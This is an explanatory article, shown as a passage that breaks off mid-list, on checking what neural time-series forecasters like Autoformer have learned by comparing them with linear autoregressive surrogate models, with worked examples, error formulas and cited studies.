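# Using simple surrogate models such as autoregression to check what a neural forecaster has learned

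## Neural forecasters, autoregressive models and the idea of a stand-in

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as the electricity a household uses each hour. Forecasting means predicting the next values from the past ones. Statisticians have long done this with linear formulas short enough to write on one line. Much forecasting is now done with neural networks, which contain thousands or millions of fitted numbers. Such a network, called a neural forecaster, may predict well even though its users can't tell whether it learned a daily rhythm, a rule of thumb like "the next hour resembles this one", or some accident of the training period. One way to find out is to take a simple model that people can understand, usually a linear autoregressive model, and check how closely the network resembles it, either in its forecasts or somewhere in its interior. *Enforcing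 Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2024) is the most developed example of this approach, and it gives finance and energy demand as fields where it is a problem if people can't understand how a forecaster works.

### The forecasting task

A forecaster receives an input window, the last *I* values of the series, and returns the next *O* values, where *O* is the horizon. Often there are several series. With *d* of them, the input is a table of *I* rows and *d* columns, and the output has *O* rows and *d* columns. One common benchmark records the hourly electricity consumption of 321 customers from 2012 to 2014, so *d* is 321. In *Autoformer*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave their networks 96 hours of this record and had them predict the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 hours (4 to 30 days). They split the record chronologically, using the first 70% for training,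 the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing.

Two scores measure how far the forecasts miss. Write *y* for a true value, *ŷ* for the forecast of it, and *n* for the number of values forecast:

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *ŷ*)²

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*y* − *ŷ*|

Mean squared error (MSE) gives large misses more weight than mean absolute error (MAE) does. One miss of 4 adds as much to the MSE as sixteen misses of 1, but only as much to the MAE as four. Researchers mostly train on MSE and report both. Errors tend to grow with the horizon. On the electricity data, Wu and colleagues report that their own network's MSE rises from 0.201 at 96 hours to 0.254 at 720.

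### Inside a transformer forecaster

Many neural forecasters are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translating text. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original) for each position in a sequence. A position is roughly a word in text and a time step in most of the forecasters discussed here. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main blocks.

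The attention block moves information between time steps. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each step's vector. It compares the query of one step with the keys of all the steps, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight copies of this operation, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and an output of 64 numbers per step. The feed-forward block comes next and processes each time step separately. It expands the vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and maps the result back to 512.

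Each block has a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. The block therefore modifies the vectors it receives rather than replacing them. Information can travel around a block as well as through it, which makes it hard to tell where a network stores something.

The layers form two groups: an encoder that processes the input window, and a decoder that produces the output using the encoder's result. In translation, the decoder produces one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) removed that loop for forecasting. Its decoder receives recent known values followed by zeros as placeholders for the future, and predicts the whole horizon in one pass, so an early mistake does not feed into later steps.

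Forecasters of this family also use the calendar as input. Zhou and colleagues add learned vectors for features such as the hour, weekday, month and holidays to the vector of each time step. *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2026) writes the network as a function of three tables, which contain the past values, the past timestamps and the future timestamps. Each timestamp consists of four numbers, for hour of day, day of week, day of month and day of year. A transformer can therefore get a daily cycle from the values 24 hours earlier or from the hour of day. A model that receives only past values has just the first option, so two forecasters can agree closely on a daily cycle while deriving it from different inputs.

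The running example is Autoformer, a network by Wu and colleagues that originally had two encoder layers and one decoder layer. It is no longer new, but researchers still commonly compare other methods against it. For example, *FourStat* (2026), a method for detecting anomalies in time series, includes it among its forecasting baselines. Autoformer differs from the standard transformer in two ways.

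Autoformer's first change is a decomposition block, which takes a moving average of the series as its trend and treats the remainder as the seasonal part. The encoder discards the trend and works on the seasonal part. The decoder accumulates the trend separately, and the forecast is the sum of the trend and the seasonal part. The second change replaces ordinary attention with a mechanism that Wu and colleagues named Auto-Correlation. Each head measures how well one sequence matches another shifted by 1 step, 2 steps and so on, keeps the few best-matching shifts, and averages the correspondingly shifted sequences, giving more weight to better matches. On hourly traffic data, the selected shifts include 24 hours (a day) and 168 hours (a week).

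Autoformer resembles an autoregressive model less closely than their names suggest. Both use a weighted sum of earlier stretches of a series, but an autoregressive model applies one fixed set of weights to the raw values, whereas Autoformer computes new shifts and weights for every input and applies them to internal vectors, with nonlinear steps in between. Whether a trained Autoformer behaves like the simpler model is an open question that can't be settled from its architecture.

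Autoformer learns from the same series it later forecasts, whereas a time-series foundation model trains in advance on a large collection of series from many sources. Users then apply the foundation model to a new series without retraining it.

### The autoregressive model

An autoregressive model of order *p*, or AR(*p*), predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last *p* values:

*x̂*ₜ₊₁ = *c* + *w*₁*x*ₜ + *w*₂*x*ₜ₋₁ + … + *w*ₚ*x*ₜ₋ₚ₊₁

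Here *x*ₜ is the latest value, *w*₁ to *w*ₚ are the weights, and *c* is a constant. Fitting the model to past data sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input.

Take an AR(2) model with weights 0.6 and 0.3 and a constant of zero, and suppose the last two values were 10 and then 12. The forecast for the next step is

0.6 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 + 3.0 = 10.2.

To go one step further, the model treats its own forecast as if it were an observation:

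0.6 × 10.2 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.12 + 3.6 = 9.72.

If the true values are 11 and 9, the forecasts miss by 0.8 and 0.72, so the MAE is 0.76 and the MSE is about 0.58.

(The word "autoregressive" has a second meaning in machine learning. There it describes any model that feeds its own outputs back in as inputs, including a translation network that emits one word at a time. Such a network need not be linear in anything. In what follows, AR always means the linear model above.)

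The weights can serve as an explanation because the model contains nothing else. In the example, the latest value contributed 7.2 to the forecast and the one before it contributed 3.0, and these add up to the whole forecast. If the latest value had been 13, the forecast would have been 0.6 higher. The weights explain the forecast in this way for every input. The two-step forecast can be inspected in the same way. Substituting the first formula into the second gives weights of 0.66 on the latest value and 0.18 on the one before, and 0.66 × 12 + 0.18 × 10 is again 9.72. The forecast at any number of steps ahead is still a weighted sum of the same two values.

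None of this is available for a transformer, because its attention weights change with the input and several layers of further processing separate them from the forecast. Even an AR model is hard to take in at a glance when it has 96 weights rather than two. Its weights also explain only how the model arrives at its forecast, not why the electricity consumption went up.

### A model in place of labels

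To check whether a network represents a concept, a researcher needs the concept's value for each input to compare with the network's internal numbers. These values usually come from human labelling. The best-known design built on such labels is the concept bottleneck model, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020).

Koh and colleagues' networks predict in two stages. One part maps the input to a short list of concepts that people have named, and another predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was a grade for the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the answer was one of 200 species. They converted an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to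 have one unit per concept. In the version they call the joint bottleneck, training minimises the error on the final answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Predicting concepts first had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the joint model had a root mean squared error of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network without concepts. On the birds, it did somewhat worse than the standard network, misclassifying 19.9% of the photographs against 17.5%. The advantage of the design is that users can edit the concepts. A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct that value, and the final grade changes accordingly.

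Koh and colleagues also looked for the same concepts inside the standard networks using linear probes, small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal numbers. The probes did clearly worse than the bottleneck models. On the bird attributes, their average error was about 9%, against about 3% for the bottleneck models, even though the standard network was better at naming the species. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network, whether a classifier or a forecaster, holds any particular human concept in a form that is easy to read out.

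The drawback of this design is that it needs labels for the concepts as well as for the final output. Radiologists had to assess each x-ray for the clinical features as well as for the final grade. The bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), networks trained on images and text can now supply the concepts for images without anyone annotating each sample. But hourly electricity readings don't come with captions, and van Sprang and colleagues consider it hard even to define meaningful high-level concepts for time series.

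Some concepts, such as the hour of day, can be read directly from the timestamp. No dataset has a column for "linear dependence on past values", and it is hard to imagine what a human annotator would write there. An AR model fitted to the series can fill in that column with its prediction for each input window. With the weights from the example, a window ending in 10 and 12 gets the number 10.2, while a window ending in 12 and 10 gets 9.6. Over thousands of windows, these predictions show what a purely linear use of the past would produce, and they can be compared with the network's forecasts or with the activity of one of its components. Van Sprang and colleagues also trained part of an Autoformer to resemble the AR predictions.

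A model used in this way is a surrogate. It replaces the labels with almost no effort, but it is less authoritative than a radiologist, who assesses the bone spur directly. The AR model's output reflects linear dependence on the past, but it also correlates with other variables, such as the time of day in a series with a strong daily cycle.

Most writing on explainable AI uses "surrogate" differently, for a model that learns from the network's outputs and not from the data. "Mimic" is a clearer name for this kind of model. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) list surrogates among the after-the-fact explanations for models that people cannot read directly, and they warn that such explanations can be misleading or unstable. Researchers in the 1990s used this approach to extract rules and decision trees from trained networks.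 LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, works on one prediction at a time: it varies the input slightly, records how the network responds, and fits a small linear model to those responses.

The difference shows up when the network has learned the wrong thing. Suppose each value in a series depends on the previous two, with weights 0.6 and 0.3, but the network has only learned to repeat the latest value. An AR(2) model fitted to the data will have weights near 0.6 and 0.3, while a mimic of the same form, fitted to the network's forecasts, will have weights of 1 and 0. The mimic describes the network, at least for inputs like the ones it was fitted on. The model fitted to the data only describes a pattern the network could have learned, so someone still has to check whether it did.

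Statisticians use "surrogate" in another sense. "Surrogate data" are artificial series that share the linear properties of a real series but are random in other respects. Statisticians use them to test the real series itself, with no neural network involved. If some statistic of the real series falls well outside the range found in the artificial ones, a linear process of the assumed kind probably did not produce the real one.

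## Fitting the simple model and deciding what it stands for

Before fitting an AR model, the researcher must choose how many past values to include, how to handle multiple series, and how to forecast many steps ahead. Each choice changes the pattern the model represents.

### Estimating the weights

The usual method is least squares. The researcher cuts the training series into overlapping windows of *p* values, pairs each window with the value that follows it, and finds the weights that make the sum of squared misses as small as possible. With *p* = 2, a series that begins 10, 12, 11, 9 gives two pairs: the window (12, 10) with the target 11, and the window (11, 12) with the target 9, writing the latest value first. If the windows form the rows of a matrix *X* and the targets form a column *y*, the weights are

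*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

A column of ones in *X* lets the formula fit the constant along with the weights. The formula has no random starting point, so two people with the same data get the same model, which is not true of a neural network. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, compared this exact solution with several published linear forecasters trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks. The trained models ended up with nearly the same weights, and the exact solution had the lower error in 72% of the settings. Toner and Darlow also show how to recover the weights when a linear forecaster wraps them in extra processing. Given a window of zeros, the forecaster returns the constant. If one of those zeros is changed to a 1, it returns the constant plus the weight at that position.

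The classical alternative is the Yule–Walker equations, which work from autocorrelations. The autocorrelation *r*ₖ is the correlation between a series and the same series *k* steps earlier. For an AR(2) model the equations are

*r*₁ = *w*₁ + *w*₂*r*₁

*r*₂ = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂

A series with *r*₁ = 0.857 and *r*₂ = 0.814 gives weights of about 0.6 and 0.3, as in the earlier example. The equations assume that the series is stationary, meaning its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. On a long stationary series, the two methods give almost the same answer. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard guarantee that if an AR(*p*) process produced the data, the least-squares estimates converge to the true weights as the series grows.

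Real series often violate these assumptions. Many economic series drift upwards for decades, so Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, converted such series to month-to-month changes before fitting their models. An AR model of changes stands for a different concept from an AR model of levels, and its forecasts have to be added back up into levels before they can be compared with a network's.

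Measurement error is harder to notice. If a meter adds random error to every reading, least squares gives the wrong weights even with unlimited data. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, simulated AR(2) series and found that this bias grew with the measurement noise. In an AR(1) model, the noise shrinks the weight. If the true weight is 0.8 and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the underlying series, the fitted weight tends towards 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64.

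### How many past values to include

One traditional guide to the order *p* is the partial autocorrelation, which is the correlation between values *k* steps apart after removing what the values in between already explain. For an AR(*p*) series it drops to zero beyond lag *p*. Another is an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each weight to a measure of the misses. With *N* training rows, *k* weights and a sum of squared residuals SSR, the two common ones are

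AIC = *N* ln(SSR/*N*) + 2*k*

BIC = *N* ln(SSR/*N*) + *k* ln *N*

and the researcher picks the order with the lowest score. With 18,000 rows, ln *N* is about 9.8, so BIC penalises each weight almost five times as heavily as AIC and tends to choose shorter models. Marcellino and colleagues let both criteria choose among orders up to 12 months, and also tried fixed orders of 4 and 12.

Van Sprang and colleagues skip the selection and set the order to the full length of the network's input. For a 96-hour window that means 96 weights. This has a clear advantage when the purpose is comparison: the AR model receives every past value that the network receives, so a disagreement between them can't be due to a value that only the network had. (The network still has the timestamps to itself.)

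A high order also lets the model reproduce daily cycles. Two lags are enough in principle if the cycle is a pure sine wave. *Autoregressive Models*, a set of course notes, derives the weights as 2 cos ω on the latest value and −1 on the one before, where ω is the angle the cycle covers per step. For a 24-hour cycle in hourly data, the weights are 1.93 and −1. But electricity use has morning and evening peaks of different heights, which no single sine wave can match. A large weight on the value 24 hours before the target copies yesterday's pattern whatever its shape. An order of 96 includes the same hour on each of the last four days but not the same hour last week, 168 hours back, so the model cannot directly copy last Saturday's pattern to this Saturday.

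The drawback is that the individual weights can no longer be interpreted. If a series repeats exactly every 24 hours, a weight of 1 on lag 24 forecasts it perfectly, but so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on lags 24 and 48, or 2 and −1. As Toner and Darlow note, least squares has a unique solution only when the training data have full rank, meaning that no lag is an exact combination of the others. Real consumption data barely meet this condition because neighbouring hours are so similar. Training on a slightly different period can therefore move weight from one lag to another while hardly changing the forecasts.

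This weakens van Sprang and colleagues' 2024 argument for using an AR model, which was that its weights are easy to interpret. A weight of −0.04 on lag 37 means very little by itself. That doesn't much affect a comparison that uses only the model's outputs, but it makes it harder to explain what the network has matched. A sensible precaution is to refit the model with a few lags, such as 1, 2 and 24. If the forecasts stay nearly the same, the shorter model is the better description.

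### One variable or many

The electricity record has 321 customers, so there are at least three ways to set up the model. The researcher can fit a separate AR model with 96 weights to each customer, fit one set of 96 weights shared by all customers, or fit a vector autoregression, in which each customer's forecast depends on the past of every customer. With 96 lags, a vector autoregression needs 321 × 96 = 30,816 weights per customer. The training part of the record has only about 18,000 hours, so least squares would have infinitely many solutions that fit it perfectly.

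Separate models represent each customer's own habits, while the shared model represents a rule that holds across customers. Only the vector version can represent one customer's use predicting another's, which a network that takes in all 321 series at once might well exploit. Van Sprang and colleagues describe their surrogate as a linear combination of a variable's own past values, so it leaves out links between customers. If the network relies on those links, its forecasts will differ from the surrogate's even if the network is entirely linear.

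Rescaling the input changes the concept too. Many linear forecasters subtract the window's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and reverse both steps after forecasting. Toner and Darlow prove that this forces the weights behind each forecast to sum to one. If every value in the window rises by 5, the rescaled model's forecast therefore rises by 5. In the AR(2) model with weights 0.6 and 0.3, the forecast rises by only 4.5, because it is pulled back towards the series' long-run mean. So a network that rescales each window, as many do, may forecast a different level from an ordinary AR model but the same daily pattern.

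### Forecasting many steps ahead

An AR model predicts one step ahead, while the network predicts 96. The iterated method extends the AR model to 96 steps by feeding its predictions back in as inputs, as in the earlier two-step example. The direct method fits a separate regression, with its own weights, for each of the 96 forecast hours. For one customer, with 96 hours of input, that makes 9,216 weights.

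Econometricians have long argued about whether iterated or direct forecasts are more accurate. The iterated method has fewer weights and estimates them more precisely, but if the one-step model has too few lags, its errors carry forward. Marcellino and colleagues compared the two methods on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons of 3 to 24 months. Iterated forecasts were usually modestly more accurate, and their advantage grew with the horizon. For wages, prices and money, direct forecasts beat iterated forecasts from models with few lags, but not those from models with many lags.

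Green and colleagues show why the two methods can look interchangeable for linear models. Iterating an AR(2) model with weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ gives two-step weights of *b*₁² + *b*₂ and *b*₁*b*₂, and every possible pair of two-step weights comes from some pair of one-step weights. This proves only that suitable one-step weights exist. Least squares gives the weights that best predict one step ahead, and these can be wrong for later steps when the model's order is too low.

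When choosing a surrogate to check a network, accuracy matters less than what each method can represent. An iterated AR model applies one fitted one-step rule repeatedly. A direct model can represent any linear function of the input window, with a different function for each hour of the horizon. Autoformer produces its whole forecast in one pass, so the direct model is its closer counterpart. If a network matches the direct model but not the iterated one, its forecasts are close to linear but don't come from repeating the fitted one-step rule.

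A further problem is that a simple model's forecasts can be close to the series mean at long horizons. For a series with a mean of zero, an AR(1) model with a weight of 0.8 forecasts 0.8 times the latest value for the next step, 0.64 times for the step after, and 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 times for ten steps ahead. At 24 steps the factor is 0.005. If the latest value is 5, the ten-step forecast is only about 0.5. Zhou, Wang and colleagues give the expected squared error of such a forecast at *h* steps as the variance of the series times (1 − 0.8²ʰ). At ten steps this is 99% of the variance, so always forecasting the mean would be barely worse. The direct method does not help, because if the series really follows this AR(1) process, the best ten-step weight is also 0.107.

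At that distance, the surrogate's agreement with the network is very weak evidence of what the network has learned. Any forecaster that stays near the mean will have a small squared difference from the surrogate, whatever it has learned. Correlation ignores scale, so 0.107 times the latest value is perfectly correlated with the latest value itself, and the comparison only tests whether the network's forecast follows that one number. Reporting agreement separately for each horizon is therefore safer than averaging it over all 96 hours.

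How fast the forecast fades depends on which lags have weight. If an AR(24) model's only nonzero weight is 0.95, on the value 24 hours before the target, its forecast shrinks by 5% per day instead of per hour. After four days it still keeps 81% of the daily pattern. In a series with a strong cycle, a high order can keep the surrogate informative across the whole horizon.

### Which numbers to compare

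Comparing forecasts requires the AR model's predictions for the same future hours as the network's. Van Sprang and colleagues point out that a comparison with the network's internal representations instead requires a matching value of the concept for each time step of the input.

The values taken from the AR model could be its fitted values, which are its one-step predictions for the hours inside the window, or its forecasts for the future hours, paired in order with the input steps. Van Sprang and colleagues' 2024 version compares the network with the AR model's output, and the 2026 version refers to the AR model's activations. A linear AR model has no hidden layers, so these are presumably the same numbers, but neither version makes clear which hours they belong to. The difference matters when the AR order equals the window length, because each window then contains just enough values for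 a single prediction, and fitted values for the earlier hours would need data from before the window.

Fitted values and forecasts also test different things. In a smooth hourly series, fitted values are close to the series delayed by an hour, so a part of the network that merely passes its input along would resemble them. Forecasts differ more from the input, but they flatten further ahead, as described above.

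### What a linear model leaves out

An AR model can express persistence, a return to the mean, steady drift and regular cycles. With a constant of zero, its forecast is proportional to the input, so doubling every value in the window doubles the forecast, and reversing their signs reverses its sign. This rules out thresholds, such as air conditioning that switches on only above a certain temperature, and interactions, where the effect of the latest value depends on the one before it. After a change of regime, such as a factory closing, the right weights may be different, but the model keeps the old ones. It also assumes the same scatter around its forecasts at all times, although many series alternate between calm and volatile periods. Least squares still returns weights in all these cases. For example, if a series keeps 0.9 of its deviation after high values and 0.3 after low ones, the single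 fitted weight falls between the two and is wrong for both.

The residuals, the differences between the actual values and the one-step predictions, help to show what is missing. If the AR model has captured all the linear dependence, they should be close to uncorrelated with their own past. The Ljung–Box test combines their first *m* autocorrelations into one number:

*Q* = *N*(*N* + 2) Σ *r*ₖ² / (*N* − *k*)

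Here *N* is the number of residuals, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *m*. The researcher compares *Q* with a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *p* degrees of freedom. In *R notebook*, a set of worked course examples, a model with one fitted weight gives *Q* = 0.28 over six lags. With five degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.998, which gives no sign of leftover correlation. For an AR(96) model, the test has to cover more than 96 lags, and going past 168 would expose a missing weekly cycle. With 18,000 residuals, even trivial correlations become statistically significant, so their size matters more than the p-value.

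Uncorrelated residuals can still contain nonlinear structure. If the squared residuals are correlated over time, the variance is changing. A plot of residuals against the latest value may show a bend where a threshold lies. As a further check, the textbook chapter *Model Diagnostics* recommends fitting a larger model that contains the first as a special case. The extra term could be one more lag, or the product of the last two values if the researcher suspects an interaction. If the weight on that term is clearly different from zero, the AR model left something out, and the network may have learned it.

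### When the surrogate forecasts badly

A surrogate can have any of these failures and still be useful. On the electricity data, van Sprang and colleagues' AR model had an MSE of 0.497, against 0.201 for the original Autoformer. The network may still contain the pattern that the AR model represents, since one part of a network can hold a crude rule that other parts correct. The component they trained to resemble the AR model reached a similarity of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. A poor surrogate even has an advantage, because a network that reproduces its mistakes is less likely to do so by coincidence, whereas two accurate forecasters will agree partly because both follow the data.

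"Linear dependence on the past" is too broad a name for the concept, because the similarity of 0.80 concerns one particular AR model. That model's 0.497 doesn't show that linear dependence is weak in electricity use, since Toner and Darlow's direct linear model reached 0.133 on the same benchmark and horizon. Both models are linear, so the gap must come from how the researchers set them up, for example from the length of the window or from iterating the forecasts.

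### Other stand-ins

An AR model is only one way to replace human labels. The alternatives differ mostly in what the researcher must already know.

| Stand-in | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A record of when each value occurred | Covers only calendar patterns |
| AR model | Past values to fit it to | Overlaps with other patterns, such as the time of day |
| Components of synthetic data | A series built from known parts | Results may not carry over to real data |
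| Logical rule | Someone to write the rule and set its limits | Covers only that rule |
| Physical model | Equations and the measurements they need | Exists only for well-understood systems |
| Optimal filter | The process and the noise levels | Both are rarely known outside simulations |

Timestamps take the least work to use, but their coding matters. Van Sprang and colleagues use the hour of day, from 0 to 23, as a single feature. This puts the hours just before and just after midnight at opposite ends of the scale, although consumption hardly changes between them. Using the sine and cosine of the time of day would put those hours side by side, but it would also make a slightly different concept.

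Synthetic data allow the firmest conclusions because the researcher knows what went into them. Van Sprang and colleagues built one series from three sine waves and used each wave as a concept. *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts in Time Series Foundation Models* similarly uses synthetic series to find out which patterns the foundation model MOMENT can distinguish. For real sensor data, van Sprang and colleagues cite work by Ferfoglia and others that uses formulas in temporal logic, such as a rule that a temperature must not stay above a limit for longer than a set time. Researchers use physical models where the science is settled enough, as with networks that predict river flow.

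When the measurements are noisy, the natural simple model is an optimal filter, which keeps a running estimate of the true value and corrects it by a fixed fraction of each forecast error. In the earlier example, with a true weight of 0.8 and noise variance a quarter of the signal's, the best forecast puts a weight of about 0.52 on the latest reading, 0.15 on the one before and 0.04 on the one before that. An AR(1) model fitted to the same readings puts 0.64 on the latest and none on earlier ones. A well-trained network should come closer to the filter, and a researcher who had only the AR(1) model might mistake the network's departure from it for nonlinear behaviour.

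A concept that nobody thinks in is also a poor choice, even if it is easy to fit. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise interpretability research on time series for explaining a model's internal computations without checking whether the explanation matches how people reason about the phenomenon. A grid operator would explain a rise in demand by cold weather or the end of a holiday, and would probably get little from a list of 96 lag weights. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, move towards such explanations by using high-level patterns in the series instead of individual time points.

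## Comparing the network's forecasts with the simple model's

The simplest check is to give the network and the AR model the same input windows and compare their forecasts. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it works even on a forecaster that a company sells only as an online service. The result is hard to interpret, though, because two forecasters can make very similar forecasts without having learned the same thing.

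### Why close agreement is weak evidence

Both sets of forecasts aim at the same future values, which forces them to resemble each other. Suppose the network's forecasts have a correlation of *r*₁ with the true values, and the AR model's forecasts have a correlation of *r*₂. The correlation *r*₁₂ between the two sets of forecasts then obeys

*r*₁₂ ≥ *r*₁*r*₂ − √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are both 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.9025 − 0.0975 = 0.805. Two sets of forecasts that each correlate at 0.95 with the actual values must therefore correlate with each other at 0.805 or more, even if one comes from a transformer and the other from a grid operator's judgment.

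Two forecasts that each have a correlation of 0.95 with the true values must have a correlation of at least 0.805 with each other. If we subtract the mean from each list of numbers and treat the lists as vectors, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18.2°, so the two forecasts can be at most 36.4° apart, and the cosine of 36.4° is 0.805.

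The minimum correlation between two forecasts rises steeply with their accuracy. It is 0.28 if each forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with the actual values, and 0.96 if each has a correlation of 0.99. Real forecasts will usually correlate well above the minimum, since they would reach it only if their errors went in opposite directions. Most of the variation in hourly electricity use is the difference between day and night, so any two forecasts that get this difference right will correlate strongly. A correlation of 0.9 between a network and an AR model is therefore hardly worth reporting by itself.

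### Comparing errors

A better test is to subtract the truth from both forecasts and compare the errors. A network that has learned the AR rule should miss where the AR model misses, in the same direction and by a similar amount. If *c* is the correlation between the two sets of errors, and both average zero, then the forecasts differ from each other by

mean squared difference = MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2*c*√(MSE₁ × MSE₂)

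Two forecasters can be equally accurate and still make different forecasts. If each has an MSE of 0.13, the mean squared difference between their forecasts is 0.026 when the correlation between their errors, *c*, is 0.9, and 0.26 when *c* is zero.

Correlations between forecasters' errors are also inflated, because part of every future value is unpredictable and all forecasters miss that part in the same way. Suppose this part has a variance of 1, and each forecaster also departs from the best possible forecast by an amount of its own, with a variance of 0.1. Even if these departures are uncorrelated, the errors correlate at 1/1.1 = 0.91.

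With simulated data, the researcher knows the best possible forecast and can subtract it from both forecasts before correlating what remains. That forecast is unknown for real data, so the researcher needs a third forecaster for comparison. If the network's errors correlate at 0.93 with the AR model's and at 0.92 with those of a rule that repeats yesterday's values, the correlation gives no particular reason to choose the AR model as a description of the network.

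### Looking where the rules disagree

Most windows can't distinguish between two sensible rules, so it makes sense to concentrate on those that can. Take the AR(2) model with weights 0.6 and 0.3, and a rival rule that repeats the latest value. For a window ending in 12 and then 9, both forecast 9. For a window ending in 0 and then 10, the AR model forecasts 6 and the rival 10. A network that forecasts 6.4 there is much closer to the AR model. Its position between the two is

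(network − rival) / (AR − rival) = (6.4 − 10) / (6 − 10) = 0.9

where 1 means full agreement with the AR model and 0 full agreement with the rival. A regression of the numerator on the denominator over many windows gives an overall figure, and automatically gives more weight to windows where the rules are far apart.

A network can also match the AR model's forecasts by a method less obvious than repetition. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes how attention could forecast an AR(1) series without estimating its weight. The attention head finds past moments when the series was close to its latest value and averages the values that came next. On ordinary windows, this gives nearly the same forecast as the AR model. But an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Suppose the true weight is 0.8, the history stays between −5 and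 5, and the latest value jumps to 10. The AR model then forecasts 8, while the averaging head can forecast at most 5.

The training data may contain nothing like these extreme windows, so the network may behave very differently on them than it does on ordinary days. It's safer to search the test data for real windows on which the rules disagree, and to construct artificial ones only if there are too few.

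### Sensitivity to each past value

Each weight in an AR model gives the change in the forecast when that past value rises by 1. A researcher can measure the same sensitivity in a network by changing one past value slightly, leaving the other values and the timestamps alone, and dividing the change in the forecast by the change in the input. Repeating this over many windows gives an average sensitivity for each lag, which can be compared with the AR weight, and a measure of how much the sensitivity varies between windows.

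The spread of the network's sensitivity across windows matters as much as the average. In the earlier example, the series keeps 0.9 of its deviation after high values and 0.3 after low ones. A network that has learned this perfectly will have a sensitivity of 0.9 in some windows and 0.3 in others. If the two kinds of window are equally common, the average is 0.6, which could easily match the weight of a fitted AR model. Only the spread would then show that the network has learned the threshold, since a linear network would have the same sensitivity in every window.

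A mismatch at a single lag is hard to interpret because neighbouring hours are so similar that a network may rely on lag 23 where the AR model relies on lag 24. A fairer test is to change several values together in a way that happens in real data, such as raising every value from yesterday evening by 10%, and compare how far the two forecasts move.

### The linearity score

A researcher can also fit a linear mimic to the network's forecasts and measure how much of them it reproduces. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, condensed the comparison into one number, the linearity score. For a network *f* and its best linear mimic *g*, the score is

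λ(*f*) = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / Var(*f*(*x*))

This is R-squared with the network's output in place of the true values. A score of 1 means the network's output is exactly linear in its input, and a score of 0 means the mimic does no better than a constant. Eshbaugh's experiments use tabular data, but the score also works for forecasting if *x* is the input window and each step of the horizon gets its own score.

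As a sanity check, Eshbaugh first trained a small network on the curve *x* sin *x*, with a little noise added and *x* between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network reached an R-squared of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01.

In the second experiment, on medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the mimic reproduced most of what the network did. On the actual costs, the network had an R-squared of 0.87. The mimic had only 0.67, which is worse than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data.

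The mimic was expected to lose to the linear baseline, because the baseline is by definition the linear model closest to the costs, at least on the data used to fit it. The size of the gap is more surprising. If both are exact least-squares fits to the same data, the gap of 0.11 is the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. Since the network's total error is only 0.13, it would have learned the nonlinear part of the problem almost perfectly and the easy linear part badly. Differences in how the models were fitted and tested may explain some of this, and readers shouldn't rely heavily on the exact figure of 0.67.

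The mimic does not explain 8% of the variance in the network's predictions, and the network's advantage over the linear baseline is about the same size, at 0.09. The linearity score can therefore be high even if the mimic captures none of that advantage.

Eshbaugh's third experiment tested the score on unfamiliar inputs. Eshbaugh trained the network to predict Californian house prices using homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the poorest and richest 10% each. The errors are root mean squared errors.

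| Homes | Linearity score | Network's error | Mimic's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The score is nearly the same for the middle group and the richest, yet the network is much better than its mimic for the middle group and worse for the richest. The score measures how linear the network is on a given set of inputs, not how accurate its forecasts are. A score from one set of inputs also doesn't carry over to another, as the drop to 0.289 shows. For example, a score from ordinary weeks of electricity use can't establish that the network is linear during a heatwave.

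A mimic answers a different question from an AR model fitted to the data, and the two together narrow down what the network has learned:

- If the linearity score is close to 1 and the mimic's forecasts match the AR model's, the network is applying the AR rule on those inputs.
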